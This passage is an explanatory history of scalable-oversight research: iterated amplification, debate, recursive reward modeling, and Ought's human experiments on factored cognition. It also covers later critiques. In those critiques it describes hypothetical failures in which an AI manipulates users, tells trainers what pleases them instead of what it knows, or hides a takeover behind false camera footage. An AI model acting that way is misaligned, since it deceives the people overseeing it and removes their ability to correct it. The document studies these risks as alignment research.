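# Why Ought, OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center moved away from amplification research

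## What was amplification, and who was working on it in 2018?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or even judge. A person splits such a task into parts, gives the parts to copies of an AI system and combines the results. The system then learns to produce the combined result on its own, in one step. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the AI laboratory OpenAI, was its main developer. In 2018 OpenAI was testing the method on machine learning models, while Ought, a small non-profit in San Francisco, was preparing to test whether people can split up hard thinking the way the method requires. Researchers now count amplification as a form of scalable oversight, which aims to keep human supervision reliable when an AI can do things that its supervisors cannot judge unaided.

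A machine learning system learns from a training signal, a measure of its success. In Go, the rules provide one. For labelling photographs, a person can provide it by doing the task. Nobody could make a robot do a backflip by steering its joints, but a person can watch two attempts and say which looked better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where none of these methods works, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. Nobody can reliably tell which of two transit plans will serve a city better by looking at them, and waiting to find out takes about ten years per data point. The usual solution is to train on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with the real goal. But a system that pushes hard on a proxy can break that correlation. For example, an AI that maximizes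 users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them.

### The loop

Amplification assumes that people can split a task into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest parts themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrated both assumptions with network security. People could split "defend these servers and routers" into a question about attacks on the servers, another about attacks on the routers, and a third about how the two might interact. One of the smallest parts would be deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

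Given a person *H* and a model *X*, the procedure runs as follows.

1. *H* receives a question and writes subquestions whose answers would help.
2. Copies of *X* answer the subquestions.
3. *H* reads those answers and composes an answer to the original question.
4. *X* trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers until it can answer such questions directly.
5. The improved *X* replaces the old one in step 2, and the loop starts again with somewhat harder questions.

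Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification, because *H* with several copies of *X* should be more capable than *X* alone. Step 4 is the distillation, which compresses the slow joint system into one fast model. At first *X* answers at random, so *H* is in effect working alone, and *X* learns to answer only the questions that *H* can answer without help. *H* can then delegate those questions to *X* and answer slightly harder ones. The team needs only a small advantage over a single copy. If ten copies with a human coordinator do 10% better than one copy, *X* can still learn from them.

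In the transit case, *H* might ask which plan is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the construction question splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. When *H* combines the answers, *H* has to decide how much disruption a shorter wait for the bus is worth. Christiano and colleagues hoped that *X* would learn these value judgments along with competence. The training resembles that of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that also improves by imitating a stronger, slower version of itself (the network plus a search through possible moves). But the rules of the game determine whether AlphaZero won, whereas amplification has no outside score, and the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how *H* splits questions and combines the answers.

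Distillation matters because the human work roughly doubles with each level of splitting. If every question splits into two for ten levels, the bottom level has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 small questions, and somebody must split and recombine the 1,023 questions above them. At fifteen minutes per question, answering one top-level question takes about 512 hours of human work. With ten more levels, the bottom level would have more than a million questions.

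Distillation avoids building the tree. In each round *H* handles one question at a time with two calls to the model, and a model that has learned from round ten stands in for all 1,024 leaves. This doesn't save time at first, because each round needs many worked questions. At a supposed 4,000 per round, with one round for the smallest questions and ten for the levels above, the total is 44,000 quarter-hours, or 11,000 hours. The explicit tree would take that long to answer 21 questions, whereas the distilled model can keep answering questions of the same kind with one run each. All this assumes that the model imitates faithfully at every round, which is a strong assumption.

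Christiano also had a competitive reason for wanting a fast model at the end. If a safe system needed hundreds of hours per answer, developers would have every incentive to use faster, unsafe systems instead. The hope for safety rested on an argument by induction. If a trustworthy person working with trustworthy assistants makes a trustworthy team, and training on the team's output yields a trustworthy model, then each round preserves trustworthiness. Christiano considered the division into two subproblems the scheme's main attraction, but expected one of them to contain nearly all of the difficulty.

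### The October 2018 experiments

In their paper, Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems with known solutions. A short hand-written program took the place of the human, *H*, and split each question by a fixed rule. A second model learned to imitate this splitting, so the researchers needed to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
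|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* repetitions of one shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable at the end of a chain of definitions? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
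| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network with one-way links? | Find the first stop on the way and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Permutation powering, which means repeating the same shuffle, shows most clearly how *X* learns to answer harder questions by building on easier ones. One shuffle sends item x to position σ(x). The program can look up a single shuffle, so it can work out two or three repetitions without help, and *X* learns those. The program can then work out four repetitions by using *X* twice, for two repetitions each time, since σ⁴(x) = σ²(σ²(x)). The next stages cover 4 to 7 repetitions, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63. Working out 32 repetitions one at a time takes 32 lookups,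 but the trained model answers at once and doesn't need to split the problem in half.

In the shortest-path task, the splitting rule is less tidy and perhaps closer to real work. Because the best first stop is not known in advance, the program gets one suggestion from *X* and another from either *X* or a random choice of neighbouring point. It then gets distances from *X* and keeps the closer of the two. The suggestions and distances are both poor at first, but improvements in each help improve the other.

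Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning, in which the model trains directly on correct answers. Amplification was at most modestly slower to learn the five tasks, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, too many for a human expert to write. Amplification was meant to match supervised learning with less information, and it did so on these tasks.

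This is evidence about the machine half of the scheme. It was not obvious beforehand that a model could learn stably from a teacher made up largely of copies of itself, since the teacher's answers change as the model learns. Errors could have compounded, and they did accumulate a little. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than *X* was one level below, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below. But the drop in accuracy was small enough for training to continue.

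The paper did not test the human half of amplification, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out. The program never misread a question or overlooked a consideration, and every task had a clean splitting rule that its designers knew in advance. The program could look up the facts needed to answer the smallest questions, so those answers were always correct and "no ground-truth labels" applies only to the composite questions. The researchers had also chosen the mix of training questions to include every subquestion the program might ask, but nobody has a list of every subquestion for transit planning. OpenAI said the idea was in its very early stages, that it planned to bring in people later, and that it was already working on more realistic problems.

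### HCH, debate and recursive reward modeling

Three neighbouring ideas from the same years recur in the history of amplification.

HCH, a deliberately circular abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal that amplification tries to approximate. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that same person would with access to the same machine, and so on. The person is in effect consulting an endless tree of copies of themselves. HCH involves no training, and nobody could build it. Christiano, who proposed it, used it as the best available definition of what a person would conclude on full reflection. He did not claim to know whether a trainable version could match the abilities of the underlying AI.

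*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the human a different role, as the judge of a debate. Two AI systems propose answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and the human then picks the winner. For example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested a small version on images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose them.

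The three came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and the two methods have much in common. Both explore a tree of questions too large for anyone to read, and in an idealized mathematical model both let a weak supervisor settle the same very large class of problems. An amplified system gathers answers from across the tree, each from a separate copy of the model with no side to defend, while a debate follows only the branch on which the opponents disagree. The human in amplification does part of the thinking, by splitting questions and recombining answers, and trains the model by example, whereas the human in debate only decides who won. Christiano and Irving suspected that either both methods would work or neither would. Debate is still an active research subject, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian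 AI Safety Institute.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed recursive reward modeling in November 2018. In plain reward modeling, people rate what an AI does, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI is trained to get high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that AI systems trained in this way should help people rate the next, more capable system. One example was an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to grade them is slow, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person grades the novel using those reports. Leike and colleagues classed their method as an instance of iterated amplification with a different training step. Christiano's experiments divided the work of producing an answer, whereas recursive reward modeling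 divides the work of evaluating one, on the assumption that evaluation is usually easier.

### Ought and the human side

All of these proposals need people to be able to break hard thinking into small pieces, which nobody had shown they could do. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought, and its main project in 2018 was called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The project's hypothesis was that hard thinking can be done this way even when each worker sees only a small part of the problem.

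Ought planned to give each participant a question and a private workspace for perhaps fifteen minutes. The participant could take notes, reply, or pass subquestions to other people, who would know only as much about the larger problem as the subquestion contained. These limits were deliberately strict. If a group working under them could solve a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a student normally reaches after weeks of practice, then a model trained to imitate short pieces of work might in principle do so too. If the group could not, a better training algorithm would not make the scheme work. Ought mostly left automating the participants for later.

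Ought had close links to OpenAI. Christiano sat on Ought's board and gave it money. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that recommended a $525,000 grant to Ought. Open Philanthropy expected the grant and Christiano's money together to pay for up to three new staff and one to three years of work. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018) lists the award date as May 2018.

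The main test of the human assumption therefore fell to Ought, a very young organization. By that summer it had built two prototypes, a web application named Mosaic and a command-line tool named Patchwork, mainly with contractors. It had run only informal trials in which one person did all the splitting, and it admitted that it should already have tried the simplest version with several people. Ought thought its constraint was finding staff, not money. That autumn it ran a relay in which programmers passed unfinished code to one another.

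At the end of 2018, amplification had a training procedure that worked on toy problems. Researchers at two of the leading AI laboratories had made related proposals, and a funded group was starting on the question that the toy problems left open. Within a few years, Ought, OpenAI and Christiano had all changed direction. Ought was building a research assistant called Elicit. OpenAI had put its alignment work into learning from human feedback, and later into models that criticize other models' answers. Christiano had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, which worked on getting an AI to report what it knows.

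## What did Ought's experiments with human participants find?

In 2018 and 2019 Ought tested whether people could answer questions in small, separate pieces, and then whether they could check answers that way. It got neither to work reliably. But most of the experiments were trials of the method, and Ought said at the time that the early ones were not meant as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

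### Answering in pieces

The earliest experiment concerned distillation more than splitting. Ought (2018) and researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked people to judge how likely political statements and numerical estimates were to be true. Each person judged each statement several times, with more time to think each round. Because careful human judgments are expensive to collect, the researchers hoped a model could learn to predict them mostly from quick ones. The data proved a poor test of this idea. Two researchers who predicted the careful judgments by hand did about as well as simple models, which suggests there was little pattern to find. Stuhlmüller alone had spent about 400 hours on the project when Ought shelved it until it could use data from factored cognition instead.

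Ought began group experiments on splitting that autumn in Mosaic, its web application. It had expected a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than it looked, so the sessions had to wait for an automatic scheduler. Ought then held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In nearly all of them, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

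A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split it into subquestions, roughly twelve times as long, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought time limits were part of the problem because they made people frantic, and it planned to limit how much participants could read and write instead. It also added "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time, who directly answered subquestions that a group could obviously have split further. This saves a lot of work but relies on someone's judgment of which parts are easy. Overall, Ought found that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that practised participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably, but doubted that these questions had tested the hardest part of the problem.

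Another of Ought's ideas for reducing the human work in large trees was to record what people did and replay it whenever the same situation came up. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a command-line prototype of this called Affable. He worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by answering questions about them. The program could then use his recorded answers to evaluate every other expression in the language on its own. So a finite amount of human work can, in principle, cover an unlimited amount of computation. But passages of English prose mostly don't break down into the same few cases again and again, as expressions in a formal language do. Mosaic had no such automation, so people did all the work in the experiments.

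In the relay experiments, participants worked one after another instead of in a tree. Ben Goldhaber, a contractor, gave programmers puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before the next player took over. By December 2018, 98 people had signed up. They had taken 281 turns, about 47 hours of work in all, and solved four of the 40 problems they worked on.

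That result is less bad than it sounds, because the relays had little time. The average problem got seven turns, or 70 minutes, and Goldhaber estimated that one of his players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Most relays therefore stopped at about the point where a lone programmer would have finished, with no extra time for each newcomer's reading. Some of the players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, so it's hard to say how many failures the relay format caused.

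The relays' failures are more informative than their score. In the longest relay, 41 players worked on one problem for nearly seven hours, and a one-line bug was still there at the end because nobody could find it in their ten minutes. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The same player did well when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which needs no understanding of the larger puzzle. This was factored cognition working on a small scale, but it depended on somebody having found the right piece to separate. The relay also didn't require players to split the problem, since each of them could read all of it, so it mostly tested how well they handed work over.

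### The switch to judging answers

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers and began asking them to compare answers that others had produced. In factored generation, a participant asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" lists the nouns. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one. In both methods, participants can split the task and pass parts of it on.

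Ought gave four reasons for the change. One was that if experts or AI systems trained in the ordinary way can already produce good answers, rebuilding that ability out of small pieces is wasted effort, and people only need a way to tell which answers are good. Ought also expected that checking an answer would be easier than producing one in many cases. For example, confirming that a completed Sudoku is correct takes far less skill than completing it.

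The third reason was that any interesting task needed an enormous tree. Oracles could handle most of the tree and leave participants the hardest branches, but someone had to identify those branches. The natural candidate was an adversary, who would win by finding a place where the splitting failed. An exercise in which an adversary looks for weak points in an answer is already close to factored evaluation.

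The last reason for the switch concerned training. Factored generation produces examples for a model to copy, but a model that can't copy them perfectly will make mistakes, and the examples don't show which mistakes matter. Comparisons between answers can serve as a reward that ranks imperfect answers too. Stuhlmüller described the switch as a move from amplification that distils by imitation to amplification that distils by reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a score.

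The size of the trees is the only one of these reasons that Ought said it learned from experiments. It could have made the other arguments in 2018, and DeepMind's recursive reward modeling had already relied on the idea that evaluation is usually easier.

### The honest expert and the liar

In the new experiments, participants played a game. It starts with a question, such as what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thinks of an album. Two experts who have read the review propose different answers. One is honest, and the other wants a judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer. The judge can read at most 650 characters, so never sees the whole review. The experts may lie about anything except the wording of quotations and where the quotations appear in the text.

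The judge can ask the experts up to six questions. Each question starts a new game. Both experts answer the question, and a different judge, under the same limit, decides whose answer is honest. That judge can ask questions too, and this continues until a judge decides without asking any. The set-up imitates a person supervising AI systems that know more than the person does. It succeeds only if the honest expert wins consistently, even against a very capable liar.

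By October 2019 more than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played to win. Players came up with some, but many were too specific to the rules of this game or to Pitchfork reviews. Ought's staff also found it difficult to come up with good strategies. One idea was to divide each answer into separate claims and demand evidence for every one. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use for choosing between them, and then follow it. Ought thought several of these strategies were promising but that none was sufficient by itself.

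Carelessness was also a problem. Even good participants sometimes misread a question, and a single mistake could let the liar win. Ought's remedy was to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote, which multiplies the work.

The trees of subquestions were already too large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months, and nobody reached an answer to the original question. Ought had given up factored generation partly because of large trees, and the switch had not solved that problem. Ought then tried a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path to explore and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. This is much closer to debate, where the opponents also follow only the branch they disagree about.

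In 2019 Stuhlmüller defended the small scale of the experiments. He wrote that their purpose so far had been to get good feedback on the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week, and that stopping at any point to expand the current version would have been a mistake. By that autumn Ought had also stopped relying on players to find strategies. Its staff would devise strategies and test them in single-layer trees before adding more layers.

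### Checking arguments about film reviews

The last experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, dropped the questioning. Experts wrote out a whole argument in advance, and each judge saw and checked only one step of it. In debate as Irving and colleagues had described it, the judge usually sees the entire exchange.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then made the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the fullest version, called depth 2, several subclaims supported the main claim, and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. At depth 1, the quotations supported the main claim directly, and at depth 0, the judge saw only the claim. At depths 1 and 2, a second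 expert tried to undermine each step with other quotations from the review.

At depth 2, some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely it was to be true if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the step if their combined estimate was high enough. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

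Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, an average of 4.2 per tree. At depth 0, participants had no evidence and were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the original 51 claims.

Ought mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims. It therefore looked for the settings at each depth that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

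| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Ought's counts cover 51 trees at depths 0 and 1 but 49 at depth 2, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Rejecting every claim unread would have been right 51% of the time. Judges clearly did better than that with evidence, but the second layer of argument may have added nothing. They reached 33 correct verdicts at depth 1 and 34 at depth 2, and Ought said its results did not show whether the two differed. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read, up to 600 characters rather than 400. The uncertainty about depth 2 matters because factored cognition is meant to let deeper trees handle what shallow ones can't.

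Even these figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data. One was which of the judges' estimates to use for a step, anywhere from the lowest to the highest, and the other was how high that estimate had to be. The best combination at depth 2 used almost the lowest estimate and required it to be above 23%, so one very sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. Using the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest, with a threshold of 50%, reduced accuracy to 0.59 and precision to 0.60. Using the middle estimate with a threshold of 75% reduced accuracy to 0.55, and only a quarter of the true claims were accepted. Few combinations did well, because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, so even false claims mostly got average estimates above 50%.

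The scores still gave some indication of which claims were false. With the 25th-percentile estimate as each step's score, nine of the false claims had a step below 25%, compared with only one true claim.

Part of the low recall follows from the weakest-link rule. Suppose judges accept each valid step 90% of the time, independently of the others. A true claim with 4.2 steps is then accepted with probability 0.9^4.2 ≈ 0.64, so the method rejects more than a third of true claims. On the same assumptions, the recall of 0.42 at depth 2 corresponds to accepting about 81% of valid steps. Errors matter less when the claim is false, because the judges need to catch only one bad step.

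Judges have to be much more reliable in larger trees. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would one day settle claims that depth-2 trees could not. With the same amount of branching, a depth-5 tree has about 150 steps, so judges would have to accept 99.93% of valid steps to accept 90% of true claims. If they checked only one disputed path, as in Most Interesting Branch, there would be five steps and 98% would be enough. Having more judges per step can raise the rate, but only when their mistakes are independent, which they are not if a quotation misleads everyone.

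Ought reviewed the errors made with a 50% threshold, at which nine false claims were accepted and twelve true ones rejected. Some quotations were misleading. For the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists, the supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which suggested they were teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of the characters is a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters. In eight of the nine cases where a false claim was accepted, judges failed to notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. The opposing expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and no quotation could identify a gap in the other expert's argument.

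Ought could easily fix the rule about rebuttals by allowing them to be claims with their own evidence. The scattered clues are a more fundamental problem, because factored cognition needs each step to be sound when viewed alone, and here the step looked sound until one had read the rest of the text. The same problem also led judges to reject true claims. Six of the twelve they rejected rested on indirect evidence, such as a long paragraph whose tone conveys approval although no single sentence does. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

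The experiment had other weaknesses. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and had instructions to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees. There were so few participants that many judged several steps of the same tree, though Ought tried to exclude judgments that this had influenced. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the experiment in his Alignment Newsletter, advised against reading much into the low accuracy, since tasks with clearer answers than film reviews might go better. Ought similarly suggested trying arguments about arithmetic.

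### Did factored cognition fail?

Ought's January post listed many improvements for the next round, but no such round followed. Ought later wrote that it had wrapped up the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. In an AI Alignment Forum comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened and what it implied for the approach.

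Many people concluded that factored cognition had failed. In a later forum question, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, the questioner assumed this and added that it had made many people pessimistic. The questioner doubted that the failure counted against amplification, because Ought had insisted on pieces of work that a person could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require.

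Ought set out to show that the honest expert wins consistently and that deeper trees do better, and it showed neither. But the hypothesis is about what people can do with good strategies and enough practice, and the experiments ended while Ought was still looking for those strategies. Its largest well-measured trees had a handful of steps. The results are mildly discouraging about how easily people can divide up their thinking, but they don't settle whether it can be done. Ought still backed the idea in August 2022, and by then was applying it with language models instead of human participants.

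John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the experiments had only confirmed the obvious, though he praised Ought for running them. He framed his argument as a deliberately uncharitable rant. He wrote that anyone who has worked in a company knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. In his view, bureaucracies are incompetent even though most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, because good ways of dividing a problem are rare and hard to find. Another participant in the discussion gave an example from engineering, in which the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, but nobody will see that if different people are responsible for the laser and the algorithm. Wentworth also worried that workers in a large tree would pass on whatever convinced them, so the messages that reached the top might be the most persuasive rather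 than the most accurate.

Wentworth cited the relay as confirmation. A player had told him that the shared documents were mostly useless and that eventually someone would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. He also recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do when Ought's experiments failed. Christiano answered that he would go back to more foundational research.

Shah replied that he had expected the relay to go this way. Before anyone had played, he had estimated that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long by relay as alone, which meant over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. He thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible, and considered it plausible that the fifth player would read the problem, ignore the earlier notes and see the answer. Wentworth's informant described something very similar. Because Shah predicted this result and still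 had hopes for amplification, the result can't be strong evidence against it.

In a separate discussion, Shah said he thought Ought had looked for tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would show that factored cognition can't work. An example of the first kind is getting people who haven't read a textbook to solve its hardest exercise. Shah didn't expect a small group to manage this without extra tricks, and he thought amplification could succeed even if no group ever did. His description fits Ought's ambitions better than the experiments it completed. Those used exam questions, puzzles and short reviews, most of which one person can finish in about an hour or less, so slow and unreliable work on them is harder to dismiss.

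The main disagreement was about whether human organizations are a good guide to trees of AI workers. Shah thought they were a poor one because employees have their own aims, while a model trained for a task might simply do it, and identical copies should conflict less. He also argued that amplification could reach a much larger scale. If every worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use methods that no company can. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could argue for anything by hoping the trend reverses at some enormous size. Shah accepted that scale helps only if modest-sized teams already do somewhat better than individuals, which he believed they do. He also granted that the spread of persuasive messages could become a major problem.

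Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, thought the two sides could trade real-world examples forever. She was more interested in how researchers could learn from each other's results, for instance by registering experiments in advance. Wentworth disagreed, replying that existing organizations are by far the easiest source of evidence. He argued that because amplification works only if most intellectual problems can be divided, a steady supply of counterexamples would be enough to refute it.

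Shah did persuade Wentworth that a tree of AI workers could use far more sophisticated procedures for working together than a company could. A company has to train every employee in a procedure, whereas the tree reuses one model, which has to learn it only once. Wentworth said that if this was what would make such a tree outperform a human organization, it should be central to the proposals, and people should be testing such procedures on human groups right away. He added that some of Ought's work had roughly done that, and that he knew of nobody else who was trying.

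## What problems did researchers find in amplification and debate?

By early 2021, researchers had three main reasons to think amplification might fail even if people can divide up hard thinking. First, a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. This is logically true, but researchers had only intuition about how far it applied to amplification. Second, a model may learn facts that no assistant can explain to the overseer. Researchers had proposed this as a way training could go wrong, but nobody had observed it. Third, a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. OpenAI saw this in experiments with people, and theorists have since proved results about when debate can overcome this problem.

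### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote down his objections to amplification in March 2018, and Christiano replied to each. Yudkowsky had asked what the scheme would look like without distillation. Christiano described people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another, none of them seeing the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, an English speaker in a room produces sensible answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding the answers. If one answer were an order for a meal, the person's own tastes would not influence it.

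Yudkowsky argued that workers' good intentions affect only what the workers understand, and that a tree of workers that can match a powerful AI must handle ideas that no single worker understands. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. If each worker started the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, Yudkowsky couldn't see how any number of them would invent the technique, unless they were carrying out the steps of some larger program that they didn't understand. In that case, the program's aims would matter rather than the workers' aims.

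Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought an AI becomes misaligned because something in the system searches hard for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do this kind of search, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could together carry out a harmful search, and that amplification would then have achieved nothing. He thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about whether thinking can be split up, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. Ought's experiments began this work but never tested tasks nearly as hard as Yudkowsky's.

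Yudkowsky also objected to the imitation step. A perfect copy of a good person is as good as the original, but a copy that only passes for the person could differ in any way that people can't detect. He compared this to asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it's much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. He also thought that an AI able to imitate people almost perfectly would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

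Christiano accepted in 2018 that perfect imitation was unrealistic, and his plan already relied on two unsolved techniques besides amplification. He wanted to give the overseer insight into the model's internal workings, and to find the situations in which a model would behave badly before it encountered them. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

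Searle's room is enough to prove Yudkowsky's general point. Yudkowsky also claimed that people who each work for only a day can't reach advanced ideas in a way they understand, but this was an intuition that neither he nor Christiano could test at the time. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate, but didn't think other approaches avoided them. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

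### Facts that no assistant can explain

In 2020 Christiano described a problem he called inaccessible information. People can train an AI to predict what Alice will say next, because they can compare its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the AI may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a claim about her thoughts. Similarly, people can check what appears on a computer screen more easily than they can check whether an intruder controls the computer.

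Trainers could ask the AI about Alice's thoughts and reward answers that seem plausible and consistent. A model that reported what it had inferred about Alice would score well, but so would a model that predicted which answers the trainers would like. The second model would score higher whenever the truth seemed wrong to the trainers. Christiano thought it might also be simpler, because it wouldn't need extra machinery to put what it had inferred about Alice into words.

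Amplification is supposed to help the overseer by providing assistants who can explain things, but Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a hypothetical case in which they can't. An AI learns about the physical world from many videos by searching through possible models of physics and keeping one that predicts well. This model can predict what a camera will show, and also what happens out of the camera's view, such as what code a nearby computer is running. The search took far more work than the AI can do when it answers a question, and produced too many intermediate results for the AI to remember. The AI therefore has the conclusions without the reasons, and the overseer can't divide the search among assistants.

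The overseer must therefore choose between relying on the model and losing to competitors who use it. If the overseer relies on it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras and show false, reassuring footage. Facts about what is happening off camera would expose the plan, but amplification provides no way to learn them.

Christiano's other example was a model that learns to translate by reading an enormous amount of text in two languages, without a dictionary or any translated passages. Its choice of a word may depend on faint patterns across millions of sentences. Someone who speaks only one of the languages can't check that choice, and splitting the question into parts doesn't help, because no small set of sentences contains the reason. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the same limit in a 2021 podcast interview with Filan. If a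 model defends a claim by saying that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data, a judge could confirm this only by going through the data.

The story depends on three premises that researchers could test separately, though Christiano had no experiments on any of them. The first is that strong models contain useful knowledge that they can't justify step by step. The second is that anyone who ignores such knowledge will fall behind. He supported this one with an analogy to a company that bases every decision on easily measured results and so runs down whatever it can't measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality. The third is that training for plausible answers produces the model that pleases people rather than the honest one.

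The first premise has since gained some support from theorists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI's advantage over people probably lies more in facts it has learned than in computing power, which theorists usually assume in the mathematics of debate. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve a problem that is intractable in the worst case, and they think it can do so because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

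Christiano concluded in 2020 that amplification and debate alone were unlikely to be enough as AI systems became more capable. But when a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic about amplification, he said no and still called it by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. He was looking for its hardest cases because he expected them to be hard for other methods too.

### Imitative generalization

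His proposed repair was imitative generalization. In ordinary training, a computer searches for whatever model best predicts the data, and nobody needs to understand the result. Imitative generalization searches instead for a set of notes that a person can understand, perhaps with the help of assistants, and use to predict the data. In symbols, the aim is to find the notes *z* that maximize

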